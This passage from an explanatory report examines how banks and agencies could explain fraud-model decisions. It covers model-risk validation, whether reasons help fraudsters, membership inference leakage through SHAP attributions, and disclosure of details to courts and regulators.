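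The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, or fixed rules with no statistical basis. It could therefore cover only part of a fraud system, applying to the decision-tree model but not to a rule that sends every order above $2,000 to review, or to the language model that writes the rationale. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for the excluded parts themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

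The guidance describes three parts of validation for the models it covers. Validation normally takes place before a bank first uses a model. The table's second column gives examples of what a fraud team could show a supervisor.

| Part of validation | Evidence from a fraud team |
|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness: whether the design, assumptions and data make sense | How the team labelled blocked payments, why it chose its features, and whether explanations pass tests of faithfulness |
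| Outcomes analysis: whether outputs match what happened | The share of flags confirmed as fraud, and the fraud found in a random sample of approved payments |
| Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still works as conditions change | Changes in scores and reasons, with the cause of each large change |

The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" as an alternative for models whose theory is hard to evaluate. It does not specify a method or a pass mark, so a bank could present a SHAP chart without having tested it. A supervisor should ask for the baseline and the results of repeated runs.

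The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent and have enough influence to get a model changed. If a supplier keeps its code or data secret, the bank should still validate the product and compare its outputs with real outcomes. A bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it, for example if a new kind of fraud spreads quickly. In that case, the guidance suggests telling those affected about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

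None of this gives customers a right to reasons. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples mainly concern a bank's losses, reporting and decisions. If a bank wrongly blocks a customer's rent payment but she stays with the bank, the mistake may barely count as model risk.

### Whether reasons help fraudsters

Banks and agencies often argue that detailed reasons would show fraudsters how to avoid being flagged. DWP, for example, keeps some of its selection criteria confidential. The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on what they would disclose.

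Suppose a thief wants to find the largest purchase he can make from a stolen account. If he sees only whether each purchase goes through, he can narrow a £1,000 range to £10 in seven attempts by halving it each time. A notice that the purchase would have passed below £400 gives him the limit after one attempt. The notice matters if the shop freezes an account after three declined purchases, because without it he would be unlikely to find the limit in time.

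Other reasons help a fraudster much less. For example, he already knows that he is using a new device, and learning that this got him flagged doesn't give him access to the customer's old one.

| Information | Use to an honest customer | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| "We first saw this device on 3 March" | She can show that the record is wrong | Very little |
| "A smaller amount would have passed" | She understands the decision | Some |
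| "Any amount below £400 would have passed" | Slightly more | He can try £399 |
| All the weights and the threshold | Hard for her to use | He can plan many purchases in advance |

The shop deliberately writes "an amount you usually spend" in its notice and gives no figure. It can reduce the risk further by sending the notice to contact details that were on file before any recent change, since a thief who has taken over an account may have replaced the email address.

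Withholding reasons mostly affects honest people. In the example of a million payments, 4,995 of the 5,795 flags are wrong, so about six honest customers would get no reasons for every fraudulent payment flagged. Most of the 4,995 may have nothing to correct, but if the facts were wrong for 5% of them, there would be about 250 mistakes that neither a replay nor an analyst reading the same false record would be likely to catch.

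The balance is different if the person flagged is the suspected fraudster, as with benefit claims. A dishonest claimant who learns that a forged bank statement led to the flag might submit a better forgery. An agency can still tell claimants which fact it doubts without saying what made it suspicious. A claimant whom the agency has confused with someone of the same name could then point out the mistake.

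### What explanations reveal about the training data

Another argument for secrecy is that explanations can harm the privacy of people whose records trained the model. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often respond slightly differently to records they were trained on, and attributions can reveal this difference.

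In a student dissertation from August 2026, *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala tested such an attack on the IEEE-CIS payments. They calculated TreeSHAP values for 2,000 payments from the training data and 2,000 others, then trained a second model to tell the two groups apart from 40 attributions and three summary figures per payment. On 1,200 payments it had not seen, the second model was right 61.67% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of about ±2.8 percentage points, which is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

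The test favoured the attacker. Gul and Homayounvala deliberately made the fraud model overfit, so it partly memorised its training cases, and they gave the attacker thousands of correctly labelled examples. They also rebalanced the data so that half of the payments were fraudulent. In a second setup, which combined models from three simulated banks, the attack was right 51.58% of the time. They describe this as residual leakage, but with 1,200 test payments it could easily be chance.

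Half of the records in the experiment came from the training data. Outside the experiment, even 61.67% accuracy may be of little use to an attacker. If only 1% of the records he checks came from the training data, and the attack is equally accurate for records that did and didn't, only about 1.6% of the records it identifies as training data will be correct.

Gul and Homayounvala did not test an attack that used only the scores, so it is also uncertain how much the explanations contributed. An attacker with every attribution can add them up to recover the score relative to the baseline, and an overfitted model tends to give more confident scores to cases it was trained on. The paper does cite earlier research in which explanations leaked more than predictions alone.

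One proposed defence adds random noise to the attributions. This reduced the attack to 49.75%, but only eight of the ten most important features stayed in the top ten. A fraud team should not use this method for customer notices, because it could give a customer a reason that the model did not rely on. The result also comes from one run with a single noise setting, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

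A written notice avoids most of the problem because it gives a customer three facts about her own order instead of 40 exact numbers, and it directly reveals nothing about other people's records. The risk is greater if a bank publishes thousands of full explanations or shares them with suppliers, which is a reason to control access to the files rather than to withhold notices.

### Showing the details to a court or regulator

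Some information may be too sensitive to give to the customer, but someone outside the company still needs to check it. In CK's case, Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

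This prevents the company from being the only judge of its own claim to secrecy. A court can also order limited disclosure. One model is the EU's trade secrets directive, which lets courts restrict documents and hearings to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Someone representing the customer could then question the explanation without the formula becoming public.

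But court proceedings are too slow for someone with a blocked card, who needs an employee who can correct the record the same day. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving CK enough information. The Court of Justice answered the remaining questions more than five years later, in February 2025, and the Vienna court still had to apply the answers.

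Disclosing reasons only to a regulator has a different limitation. The regulator can recompute scores, compare groups and test whether the reasons are faithful, which a customer can't do with a single notice. But if the shop's records wrongly list the phone as new, the regulator has no particular reason to doubt them.

| Who receives what | Errors it can expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The customer receives the facts and a way to appeal | False records, missing context | She cannot check whether the reasons are faithful |
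| A court or data protection authority receives the full details | Unfaithful reasons, unjustified secrecy | Slow, and usually needs someone to complain |
| A financial supervisor receives the validation file and caseload data | Patterns across many customers | It does not know each customer's circumstances |
| The customer receives the reasons after an investigation ends | False records | The delay or refusal has already harmed her |

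Delaying disclosure makes sense when an early warning would let someone destroy evidence. The GDPR lets national laws restrict the right to an explanation if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Where relevant, such a law must cover people's right to be told about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. Once an agency has closed an investigation and found nothing wrong, it seems to have little justification for still withholding its reasons from the claimant, except for details that would help other people commit fraud.

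For most flags, it is reasonable to give the customer the facts and a quick appeal, and to store the full explanation where a regulator can inspect it. The regulator should then compare a random sample of notices with the stored explanations and decisions. In CK's case, this comparison would have shown that the company had described the customer as having very good credit but had rated the same customer as unable to pay €10 a month.
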